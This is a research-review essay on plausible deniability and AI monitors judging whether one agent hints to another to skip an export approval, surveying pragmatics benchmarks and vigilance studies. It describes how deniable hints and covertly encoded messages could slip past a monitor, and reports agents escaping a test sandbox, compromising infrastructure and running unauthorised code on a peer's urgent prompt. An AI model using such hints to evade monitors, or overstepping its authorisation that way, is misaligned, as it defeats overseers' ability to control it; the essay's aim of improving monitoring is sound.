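Two people can both understand a hint without its meaning becoming common knowledge between them. Suppose Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Each knows that he made an advance and that she turned it down. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she was too naive to notice, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he missed the refusal. This doubt lets them carry on as friends and pretend that nothing happened, which neither could do if he had openly asked her to have sex.

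Organisations often need common knowledge before they act. Two reviewers may each suspect an agent, but neither is sure the other would support shutting it down. A written flag that states the suspected goal and is visible to both would fix this without any new evidence about the sender. So a monitor can be useful even when it reports only what each reviewer already suspected.

### Whether deniability is a matter of evidence

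Philosophers disagree about what stops the honest officer from acting. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, thinks the officer lacks knowledge, even though he can be almost sure. Peet imagines a speeding driver called Bassa, who tells the officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle the matter right now. When Lee and Pinker showed people a similar dialogue, most said there was a 99% chance that the driver was offering a bribe.

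Peet compares this with a puzzle from legal philosophy. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten bought tickets. A person picked at random from the crowd is 99% likely to have gatecrashed, yet most people feel a court shouldn't convict someone on that basis. The person could easily be one of the ten, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. Similarly, a few drivers are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer can't rule out that Bassa is one of them. According to Peet, a high probability justifies treating Bassa with caution, for example by warning him about the penalties for bribery, but blaming him requires knowledge.

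The distinction is useful for monitors because many of their options don't involve blame. A monitor can hold the export until the approver replies without accusing anyone, and the delay does little harm if the sender was innocent. Withdrawing the agent from service is more like a verdict, but the comparison with a court is still imperfect, since much of the unease about convicting the gatecrasher comes from concern for fairness to a person.

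Bassa's deniability also depends on what the officer knows about him. Peet notes that it would disappear if the officer knew that Bassa understood how fines work. A police officer rarely knows this about a stranger, but a monitor may be able to look up what a sender knows. If the sender's instructions explain that status reports belong in a separate channel, the innocent reading of the export message becomes much less plausible. The sceptics' argument applies fully to a content-based monitor because it can't use this information.

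Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou also treat deniability as a matter of evidence, but their account depends on the effect a denial would have. On their view, a speaker has deniability if a denial would make it unreasonable for the listener to treat the suspected meaning as grounds for some response. Until the speaker denies it, the listener may know what the speaker meant. Dinges and Zakkou allow for this because deniability is so common. If it always prevented listeners from knowing what speakers had said, people could seldom learn anything from one another.

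Peet objects that the officer expects Bassa to deny offering a bribe either way, since an innocent driver and a guilty one would both do so. The denial has a likelihood ratio of about one, so it can't take away knowledge that the officer already had. The same applies to a monitor that asks an agent whether it wanted the approval skipped. A bare "no" is very weak evidence, though an explanation is stronger if it contains details that the monitor can check, such as the client's name.

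Elisabeth Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* is more about which excuses a listener has to accept. It describes a speaker who says something harmless to convey something risky, relying on assumptions that the listener can supply but would struggle to prove. The speaker keeps plausible deniability if another reasonable set of assumptions would give the remark a different meaning and still make it at least minimally cooperative.

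One of Camp's examples is former FBI director James Comey's testimony to the US Senate in 2017. Comey reported that President Trump had said of an investigation into Michael Flynn, "I hope you can let this go." Comey had taken this as a direction. Senator James Risch pointed out that the president had only expressed a hope, and Comey agreed that the words weren't an order. To support his interpretation, Comey had to cite the circumstances, including that the president had spoken to him alone.

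The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that listeners can hold speakers to what they state but never to what they insinuate, because speakers can always lie about their private intentions. Camp disagrees, arguing that listeners can hold a speaker to an objectionable message if every reasonable interpretation of the remark commits the speaker to it. That commitment depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the words in context, whatever the speaker later claims to have intended.

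Camp's test suits AI monitoring fairly well, because it doesn't require determining what an agent privately intended. A monitor would list the innocent readings of the export message and check whether any fits the context. If the receiver can see the approval queue, the message is unlikely to be a plain status report, but it could still be a prompt to chase the approver. The sender would therefore keep its deniability under Camp's test too.

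Camp also considers how the listener should respond. Objecting is difficult because "That's not true" would deny only the harmless literal statement, and spelling out the insinuation lets the speaker reply, "You said it, not me." A listener who doesn't want to go along with the hint may do better to answer only the literal words. The receiver could reply, "Noted, I'll run it once the approval arrives", which blocks the suspected request without anyone having to prove it was made. An organisation could train all its agents to respond this way, though they would then be less helpful to the many colleagues who hint for innocent reasons.

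### Deniability when everyone knows

In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler argues that social rules protect some speakers no matter how good the evidence against them becomes. For example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael at a faculty meeting and remarks that nobody would ever dream of breaking confidentiality. Everyone present may know that she is accusing him of breaking it, but Michael still can't easily object.

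Berstler's explanation is that some groups divide their conversations into an official track, where everyone is courteous, and an unofficial one, where people can be as hostile as they like provided they are indirect. Members mustn't bring an unofficial insult into the official conversation, so Michael would be the one breaking the rules if he openly took offence. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), Berstler compares this to the Cold War, in which rivals fought proxy battles partly to avoid a direct one.

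Open secrets can protect a speaker in a similar way. Suppose everyone in an office knows that Mark is having an affair with a colleague, but a rule against mentioning it usually protects him. When Alejandro mutters that the office needs "fewer extracurricular activities", Mark can't protest without acknowledging that everyone knows about the affair, so the rule protects Alejandro instead.

Dinges and Zakkou deny that this kind of deniability exists. They think that in some of these cases the listener's evidence is weaker than it looks, and that in others the speaker is "untouchable", meaning that the listener has too much to lose by responding. Lucy would be untouchable if she controlled a grant that Michael needed. Berstler replies that such power has no regular connection with indirect speech. Lucy's control of the grant would protect her even if she accused Michael openly, whereas the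 two-track rule protects her only if she hints. This reply seems right, but Berstler infers the rules from familiar situations and doesn't measure how many groups follow them.

Perjury law provides a clearer case. When asked about his own Swiss bank accounts, the witness Bronston mentioned his company's instead. He escaped conviction because the offence largely covers only what a witness asserts, so proof of what he meant to convey wouldn't have changed the outcome.

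An organisation could create the same gap by accident. If its policy forbids agents to ask others to skip an approval, but counts only explicit requests as asking, then it permits hints, and a monitor with a better language model wouldn't change that. The organisation could close the gap by forbidding agents to encourage a bypass by any means, or by forbidding receivers to run unapproved exports, whatever messages they receive.

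A monitor doesn't have to follow a faculty's rules of tact, unless its training has made it avoid accusatory language. The people who review its flags may be more constrained. If everyone in a company knows that a profitable team's agents cut corners but nobody is allowed to mention it, reviewers could dismiss accurate flags about those agents.

### Speakers who decide afterwards what they meant

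The speakers discussed so far have a definite meaning in mind and are prepared to disown it. Others don't commit to a meaning until they see how the audience reacts, which the philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio calls "pied piping" in *Manipulative underspecification* (2025). The speaker leaves open several interpretations, any of which they can plausibly claim or deny. After the audience responds, the speaker commits to whichever interpretation is convenient and tries to have everyone treat it as what the speaker meant all along. Speakers can use this to avoid conflict, gain status or create an appearance of agreement.

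The sender of the export message could do the same. If the receiver runs the export and nobody complains, the sender can thank it for taking the hint, but if the receiver objects, the sender can say it was only giving an update. When the sender wrote the message, there may have been no fact about whether it meant to hint or only to give an update.

This is a problem for any monitor that tries to recover a single intended meaning, including the RSA systems, whose listeners divide their probability among possible meanings on the assumption that one is correct. The monitor may do better by inferring the goal directly, since a sender that hasn't settled on a meaning can still want the export to go out. The sender's later behaviour may also reveal its goal. If it sends the same remark to several receivers, accepts the export from those that run it, and tells those that object that it meant a status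 report, the pattern is much harder to explain innocently than any single message.

### How people respond to denials

If the sceptics are right, a denial should often protect a speaker even when listeners understood the message. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, tested how denials affect people's judgements. In one of their four stories, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he answers that he went to the laundry room. She later hears that he was with another student, Sara. In some versions, Tommy then explains that he only meant he was helping Sara with the washing machine. Tommy is either Thelma's partner, who has an obvious reason to mislead her, or her brother, who has no obvious reason to.

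In the first experiment, 507 people rated how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.9 times as high when the speaker had a motive to mislead (plausible range 1.2 to 2.9). The denial made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, 752 people judged what the speaker had originally meant. Those who read the denial were more willing to accept the speaker's new interpretation, while the motive made no detectable difference.

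In the blame ratings, people held speakers responsible for what they had conveyed whether or not the speakers denied it, which counts somewhat against the sceptics. But when judging meaning, people accepted the new interpretation about as readily from speakers with a reason to lie as from those without one, which should worry anyone who relies on human reviewers. Reviewers would be sensible to write down their own interpretation of a message before they read the agent's explanation.

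But Bonalumi and colleagues think that experiments on deniability, including their own, do not separate several reactions a listener may have. The listener may reinterpret the remark, hold the speaker responsible for its effects, and consider whether the evidence would support an accusation in an argument. Most experiments try to measure the first two without controlling for the third. Someone who answers that Tommy's meaning is "unclear" may be unsure, or may be sure but think that Tommy would win the argument.

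Only the second of these people is in the honest officer's position, so the experiments don't yet show how often people understand a message but hold back solely because they couldn't prove what it meant. The 99% figure from Lee and Pinker doesn't show this either, because it measures how people interpreted the driver's words, not whether they would have felt able to act.

### Hidden information in harmless messages

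Deniability can also protect the receiver. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, consider an observer who sees a public message and what the receiver does next. They prove how much the sender can secretly tell the receiver without either the message or the action exposing them.

Suppose a trader follows the news about a company, and the company's chief executive posts routine updates that anyone can read. The trader and the executive have secretly agreed on how the updates will depend on the news and on the company's true prospects. Cheng and colleagues impose two conditions, secrecy and plausible deniability. Secrecy requires each update to be equally common whatever the prospects are, so an observer can't learn anything about them from the update alone. Plausible deniability requires that, whatever the trader does, a trader with some reasonable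 set of preferences could have done the same after seeing only the news.

Suppose good and bad prospects are equally likely and the news is right 70% of the time. The executive could post update A when the news is right and update B when it is wrong. Update A would then appear 70% of the time whatever the prospects, so the scheme would be secret, and the trader would always learn the truth by combining the update with the news. But the trader would sometimes buy just after bad news, which the news can't explain.

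A deniable scheme has to be less informative. The executive now posts A 40% of the time, and only when the news is right. The rest of the time the executive posts B, and the news is equally likely to be right or wrong. In effect, A means "trust the news" and B means "ignore it", so the trader never has to act against the news. The scheme is still valuable to a trader who acts only when at least 90% sure, who could never trade on the news alone but can now do so 40% of the time.

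The central theorem generalises this. Call news directional if it becomes consistently more likely, or consistently less likely, as prospects improve. Under a deniable scheme, the news and the hidden message together never point in the opposite direction from directional news alone, so the sender can strengthen or soften the response that the news supports but can't reverse it. News that isn't directional, such as a report that is most common when prospects are middling, could justify any action, so deniability doesn't limit what the sender can convey after it.

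When Cheng and colleagues add secrecy, they find that the most informative schemes can reveal only a cutoff after good or bad news. After bad news, for example, the executive might be able to tell the trader that the share price will end below $40, but not the exact price.

The result assumes that better prospects favour bolder actions for every possible receiver. It also assumes that the observer knows what the receiver would do with no information, but not the receiver's exact preferences. Finally, it assumes that the observer knows how often each update appears, but not how the updates relate to the news. This last assumption is reasonable for a single exchange, but an observer who saw the same scheme many times could eventually work out that relationship. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pair could agree in advance to keep changing what the updates mean.

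The theorem supports the sceptics on message content, because a monitor that reads only the updates learns nothing about the prospects, much as it learns nothing from a sender that copies innocent senders exactly. But the theorem also requires the receiver's action to have a public justification, which limits what such messages can achieve. If an organisation's rules never allow a receiver to run an export before approval, nothing public could justify doing so, and a monitor can catch the breach without interpreting any messages. Detection is harder when the rules leave the receiver some discretion, such as which of several approved exports to run first, because a hidden message could influence that choice without leaving evidence in either the text or the action.

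## How reliably language models recover implied meaning

The three views lead to different predictions about how well language models understand hints. If a monitor can simply ask a language model what a speaker meant, strong models should do about as well as people, even on conversations that nobody wrote for a test. Those who prefer to model the speaker explicitly should expect a language model that has learned what hints usually look like to do well on familiar ones, but it may take too little account of what this speaker knew or could have said instead. Sceptics think a monitor could understand every hint and still be unable to act on it, so high scores wouldn't refute them, though low scores would give them a second argument.

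### The early tests and their Slovene descendants

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether language models could tell if an indirect answer meant yes or no. For example, if someone is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves", they mean no. Most types of model did significantly worse than people, but models trained on instructions for many tasks came closer. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, quote the study's average score for people as 86.2%, and GPT-4's scores as 82.3% with one worked example and 86.5% with five examples and step-by-step reasoning. Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2023) compared people and models on a wider range of tasks. According to Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, the models did worse than people, especially on humour and irony.

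Strong models have since achieved almost perfect scores on tests of this kind. Brglez and Vintar adapted three of the tasks Hu and colleagues had used into Slovene, and GPT-5 scored 1.00 on metaphor and humour and 0.96 on irony. They had to rewrite many of the items because jokes and idioms rarely work in translation. For example, in the English version a mother who finds her son's girlfriend unnatural calls her "100% polyester", while in the Slovene version the girlfriend "plays blind mice", which means that she is insincere. Other items stayed close to the originals, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the answers in training.

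A second Slovene test, of 240 questions, is closer to a monitor's task. It sorts remarks by which of Grice's maxims they break and includes some meant literally. In one question, a woman back from a holiday in a forest cabin says, "It was so green." She has said too little for someone who enjoyed herself, so the right answer is that she was disappointed. People scored about 0.85 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.81 with Slovene instructions and 0.82 with English ones. Open models, which an organisation can run on its own machines, ranged from 0.43 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.77 for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have superseded all of these.

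GPT-5 came close to human performance when a remark seemed irrelevant, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for people. It lagged further when a remark gave too much or too little information, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.81 to 0.84. The export message can break both maxims, so a monitor built on GPT-5 might detect the irrelevant client but miss the redundant status report.

### Conversations that nobody wrote for a test

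In July 2026, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, whose definition of cancellation appeared earlier, published a harder test called ImplicatureX. It contains 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels it. There are 46 scalar implicatures, like the one from "some" to "not all", and 31 discourse implicatures from *Wall Street Journal* articles, such as a passage implying that Fuji apples keep as long as Granny apples. The other 194 are conversational, with 144 from short invented exchanges and 50 from recorded telephone calls. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. The follow-up weakens this implication by adding that the house is unfortunately taking up their time.

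The model is given the conversation and a proposed interpretation, and answers whether it is true or false. It counts as recognising the implicature if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the follow-up lowers the probability of "true". As a human standard, 90 people rated how likely the same interpretations were, with five rating each item.

The table gives recognition scores for two of the models. "Without" means the researchers removed the conversation and asked only whether the interpretation was true.

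| Type of implicature | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking, without | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Invented exchange | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Telephone call | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The main comparison covers the largest and newest model of each type. The best model scores were 0.81 on invented exchanges and 0.60 on telephone calls. Llama scored 0.18 lower than people on the calls, a difference of nine conversations out of 50. The models did worse still when they had to recognise both the implicature and its cancellation. The best of them, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, recognised both in 0.76 of the invented exchanges and 0.40 of the calls, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for people.

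However, Llama's scores are poor evidence that it understood the conversations. On both invented exchanges and telephone calls, it scored slightly higher when the conversation was left out. It also got every scalar item right without being given the speaker's words, presumably because "some, but not all" is a safe guess about most things. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than Llama on the calls, but its score more than doubled when it was given the conversation. A monitor's designers could easily run the same check by deleting the message and asking again whether the sender wants the approval skipped. If the answer doesn't change, it reflects the monitor's prior assumptions.

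The test also has a flaw that matters for monitoring. The right answer to every recognition question is "true", so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. The smallest Qwen 3 model always favoured "false" and scored zero on all four types. A bias towards one answer may also explain why some small models beat much larger ones. In the full results, Qwen 3 4B scored 0.78 on the telephone calls, matching people, while Qwen 3 32B scored 0.48. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.70 on the calls and 0.92 without them, so it seems to accept most interpretations put to it.

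GPT-5.4's 0.44 on the calls may therefore reflect either misunderstanding or a tendency to avoid calling an unstated belief "true". People were scored by a different standard, which was probably easier to meet. A person's rating counted as recognition if it was above that person's own average, and the cancelling follow-ups in half of the items would have lowered that average. The gap between people and models may well be real, but we can't determine its size from these scores.

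Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tried follow-ups that explicitly denied the implicature, with wording such as "I don't mean to imply that". Qwen 3 32B Thinking lowered its probability for 88% of the telephone calls, but GPT-5.4 Thinking did so for only 50%. Part of GPT-5.4's failure is probably an artefact, because the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers to each question. If all ten were already "false", the follow-up couldn't lower the estimate. The open models gave exact probabilities, so even a tiny fall could be detected.

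Messages between AI agents fall between the invented exchanges and the calls. They are usually tidier than speech, but agents, like the callers, may refer to things an outsider has never heard of.

### More thinking can make a model more literal

Newer models have already superseded some of those in ImplicatureX. By October 2026, Kou and colleagues were testing Qwen3.8, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, and using GPT-6 to help label answers. Most recent models can reason at length before they reply, and developers can choose how much. For each model, Kou and colleagues varied only the amount of reasoning.

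For indirect answers like the one about the gloves, more thinking mostly improved accuracy or made no clear difference. On the questions from Ruis and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 each gained 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. On another set of indirect answers, none of 14 models did significantly worse with more thinking, and Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points.

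However, thinking made 30 of 40 open models interpret at least one of the words "some" and "or" more literally, so they less often took "some" to mean "not all" or "or" to mean "not both". GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" 20.6 points less often at its highest setting than at its lowest.

To see where the change happened, the researchers cut off the models' written reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and 1% after it finished reasoning. It seems to start with the ordinary interpretation of "some" and shift to the strict logical meaning as it reasons further.

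If every test has failed and an agent reports that "some of the tests failed", the report is literally true but implies that others passed. A monitor that treats "some" as compatible with "all" would miss this false implication, even if it had the test results.

Not every model became more literal, and the wording of the question affected the results. DeepSeek-V4 chose "not all" more often with reasoning turned on. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6 on yes-or-no questions, but the effect reversed when it had three options. Much of the original rise came from a growing tendency to say "yes", which also appeared when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. It is safest to test a monitor with the question and reasoning setting it will use.

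When Kou and colleagues ran ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B, unrestricted thinking also helped little with the telephone calls, raising recognition only from 36% to 39%. It lowered recognition on the scalar items from 100% to 65% but raised recognition of cancellations from 46% to 94%. A model that drops implied meanings more readily will score higher on cancellations even if it understands the follow-up no better.

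Kou and colleagues also ran the experiment most relevant to explicit speaker models, which tested whether language models, like people, are less ready to infer "not all" from "some" when the speaker has seen less. A panel of human annotators correctly judged all 24 scenarios they checked, but how much the speaker had seen barely affected most language models' inferences. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B inferred "not all" only 4.2 percentage points more often when the speaker was fully informed. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which showed a difference of 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort.

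This is the kind of mistake that supporters of explicit models would expect. In the export case, much depends on whether the receiver can already see the approval queue and whether the sender knows that. A monitor might have both facts in its prompt and still give them almost no weight. Ordinary code could avoid this problem by tracking who knows what, at least for facts that someone has recorded.

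### The same question in different contexts

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests how well models use context by keeping the words fixed and changing the situation. If a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop and do it. If a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she means that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses among five interpretations, and each of the four wrong ones would make sense in some other context, so guessing from the words alone is much less useful than it was in ImplicatureX.

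GPT-4o wrote the contexts and intended meanings, using 300 everyday questions and a list of 23 things a speaker might be doing, such as scolding, offering or warning. Five people then answered each item. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct even when it differed from the meaning GPT-4o had written. From these they chose 400 hard items, on which people had agreed less with the models or had rejected the meaning GPT-4o wrote.

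With a standard prompt, models scored between 0.45 (GPT-5 Nano) and 0.67 (OpenAI's o3) on the hard items, while people averaged 0.88. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65. Newer models have replaced all twelve that Arai and Ren tested. In the paper's introduction, GPT-4o is the best model, with 76%, but its score in the results table is 0.62. The table is more reliable because it lists every model and how much its score varied between runs.

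The item selection exaggerates the gap between models and people. Choosing items on which models and people disagreed was bound to lower the models' scores, and keeping only those on which four out of five people agreed made a high human score almost certain. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of 819 items. The results are therefore better evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they make them.

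One kind of error is especially worrying in a monitor. Arai and Ren call it "malintent attribution", where the model finds hostility that people don't. In their example, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older one confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. The model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it mistook confidence for condescension.

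A monitor that made this mistake would raise false alarms about helpful colleagues, and a prompt telling it to look for hidden goals could lead to more of them. Arai and Ren tried the opposite, telling models to interpret speakers generously, which helped smaller models but did little for larger ones. They say the error recurs but not how often, so we can't estimate a false-positive rate from their work.

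Another common mistake was to read too much into one detail. In one item, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to lower the volume, but the model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music. That interpretation is possible, but it requires assumptions that people didn't make. In the export case, a monitor could similarly read too much into the mention of a client.

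The human consensus matched GPT-4o's intended meaning nearly 90% of the time for insults and rhetorical comments, but less often for questions meant as indirect requests or offers. The lower agreement matters because indirect requests are what a monitor most needs to catch. The contexts also describe people's tone of voice and facial expressions, which message logs don't record.

### Whether a good writer of hints is a good judge of them

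A model that writes tactful messages may not understand tact in other agents' messages. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios in DRInQ but agreed with people on only 62% of the hard ones.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested language models as speakers and as listeners on the same items. In one task, the questions contained a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" As speakers, models had to reject the assumption in their answers. As listeners, they had to judge whether someone else's answer had rejected it. On a set of false political claims, GPT-4o judged 63% of answers correctly but rejected the assumption in only 38% of its own. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43% as a listener and 21% as a speaker.

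Many of the 14 models interpreted language better than they produced it, which could be encouraging for monitoring, but two of the strongest did the opposite in a task that involved choosing wording such as "the sun" over "a sun". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but judged other people's choices correctly 86% and 82% of the time, respectively. In a logic task, GPT-4.1 completed 69% of the conclusions correctly but judged 41% correctly, while GPT-5 was perfect at both.

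None of these tasks involves implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß warn that the results may not carry over to it. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, writing well as an assistant isn't a good enough reason for an organisation to choose a model as its monitor. If the pattern in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extended to hints, an agent could write hints that a monitor built on the same model would misjudge.

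### Speakers who want part of their audience to misunderstand

Nearly all the speakers in these tests want their listeners to understand them. None of the tests includes a sender trying to evade a monitor, who would want the receiver to understand the message and the monitor to miss its meaning.

Researchers also tend to remove messages of this kind when they build the tests. For a question to have a correct answer, most people have to agree on what the speaker meant. In DRInQ, about 81% of the items met that requirement, and Arai and Ren dropped the rest. This filter makes sense for a benchmark, but it would probably exclude a message designed to mean different things to different readers.

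The tests are also too small to show how often a monitor would find hidden meaning in innocent messages. The Slovene test comes closest, because it includes remarks with no implied meaning. GPT-5 interpreted 97% of these correctly, slightly more than people did. But there are only about 50 of them, too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

A better test would give AI agents known goals and have them write the messages. Some senders would try to get the receiver to run an export without approval and without alerting a monitor. Others would face the same delay and waiting client but would only want to know the export's status. The test should count a message as a hint only if it makes receivers more likely to identify the sender's goal or run the export. A message that no receiver understands doesn't show that a monitor missed anything.

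Three kinds of monitor would then judge the same messages: a language model asked directly, a speaker model fitted to other agents' messages, and people. Each would judge them once from the text alone and once with a record of what the sender and receiver knew. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 innocent messages with no false alarms.

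If current language models caught the hints that receivers understood and rarely flagged innocent senders, that would support asking the models directly. If they did so only when ordinary code kept track of who knew what, that would justify the extra complexity of explicit speaker models. Sceptics predict that receivers would understand many hints that no monitor could distinguish from innocent remarks. If monitors did worse than receivers who had no more information, the monitors' reasoning would be at fault, and better models might fix it. If monitors did worse only when the sender and receiver shared information the monitor lacked, a better model would help only if the organisation also gave it that information.

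## How well language models detect motives and manipulation

A monitor may correctly read the export message as a request to skip the approval and still not know why the sender wants to skip it. The sender may be trying to please an impatient client, its operator may score it on exports delivered, or it may want the files out before an audit. Language models do well on tests of inferring such motives when they are told what the speaker stands to gain, and much worse when they have to work this out from a long or ambiguous message.

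### When the test states the speaker's incentive

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that the speaker didn't mean to share. In its game, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. Player 1 had easy images, and Player 2 had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 saw either Player 1's advice or, by spying, Player 1's actual answer, and could then revise the guess. If the players were competing, Player 1 had a reason to give bad advice but no reason to get its own answer wrong.

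Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved them further when the players shared a reward than when they competed, and this difference affected the models more than it affected people. However, step-by-step reasoning made the models rely more on both advice and spied answers. In three of four cases, they closed over 60% of the gap between their guess and Player 1's number, whereas people closed 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers. This heavier reliance may be partly reasonable, since the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

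The second experiment reused the recommendation stories that Oktar and colleagues had given to people. Each language model rated the recommended product and, separately, how trustworthy each adviser was and how attractive each bonus was. Wu and colleagues entered the trust and bonus ratings into the Bayesian model of vigilance and compared its predictions with the product ratings.

| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the Bayesian model |
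|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The reasoning models did worse than the other large models, and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in one role than its average suggests. Its correlation with the Bayesian model was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, which is closer to a monitor's position. But the researchers sampled reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for most of the others, which probably made the reasoning models' results noisier. Newer models have also replaced all of these.

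The correlation with the Bayesian model measures only whether a language model's ratings are consistent with one another. A language model that rated strangers as more trustworthy than close friends could still score well if its product ratings followed the same pattern. The correlation with people's answers would expose that mistake, but the crude rule of subtracting the bonus from the adviser's goodwill also fits those answers. Wu and colleagues didn't include the shared-bonus stories on which that rule fails, so a language model could match people very well by treating every incentive as a reason for doubt. A monitor that did the same would treat agents as suspect even when their incentives match the organisation's.

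### Real advertisements

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the brand names from 300 sponsored segments of YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, correlations with the Bayesian model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

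The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially its intentions and incentives. All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The average increased from 0.06 to 0.18, and the highest was 0.31. Prompts based on Grice's ideas helped less, although a summary of Grice's theory had helped models work out implied meanings in the tests by Sato and colleagues. This contrast fits the distinction between what a speaker means and what the speaker wants.

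The Bayesian model also fitted short transcripts better than long ones, which suggests that extra material distracts the language models. With one prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for the longest quarter. This pattern is uncertain, though, because six of the 24 correlations compared are zero to about 15 decimal places, which usually means that one of the two sets of numbers barely varied.

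I would be cautious about reading the drop from 0.9 to below 0.2 as a loss of vigilance. The bonus and the adviser's closeness varied widely in the stories, whereas every YouTube speaker was a sponsored channel. When incentives and trust vary less, they explain less of the variation in even a perfectly vigilant judge's ratings. The transcripts also describe the products, and a sensible judge would use those descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been responding to signs of the speaker's competence, which the Bayesian model leaves out. Nobody measured how good the products were, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models' ratings were wrong.

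### Agents that follow advice they can see is bad

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" and set an artificial six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. Like the export message, the post worked by creating urgency, and its sender had no authority to give the permission it implied.

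Robinson and colleagues then tested how easily an adviser can mislead an agent. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tried to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best of four listings while avoiding a scam, and pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which always knew the right answer, played an adviser instructed either to help or to mislead.

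Without advice, each model solved 67% to 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by 41 points. The set contained only 24 tasks, and the largest drop, 75 points for Claude Opus 4.8, came from the four website tasks.

The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each suggested action before acting, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to evaluate the suggestions but trusted the adviser naively.

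Their remedy is a "vigilance harness" that keeps the adviser's words away from the agent's own reasoning. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants, a second rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. Ordinary code then updates λ, an estimate of how useful the adviser is. If v is the rating of the suggested action, then

p = (1 + v) × λ ÷ [(1 + v) × λ + (1 − v) × (1 − λ)]

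new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

When the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

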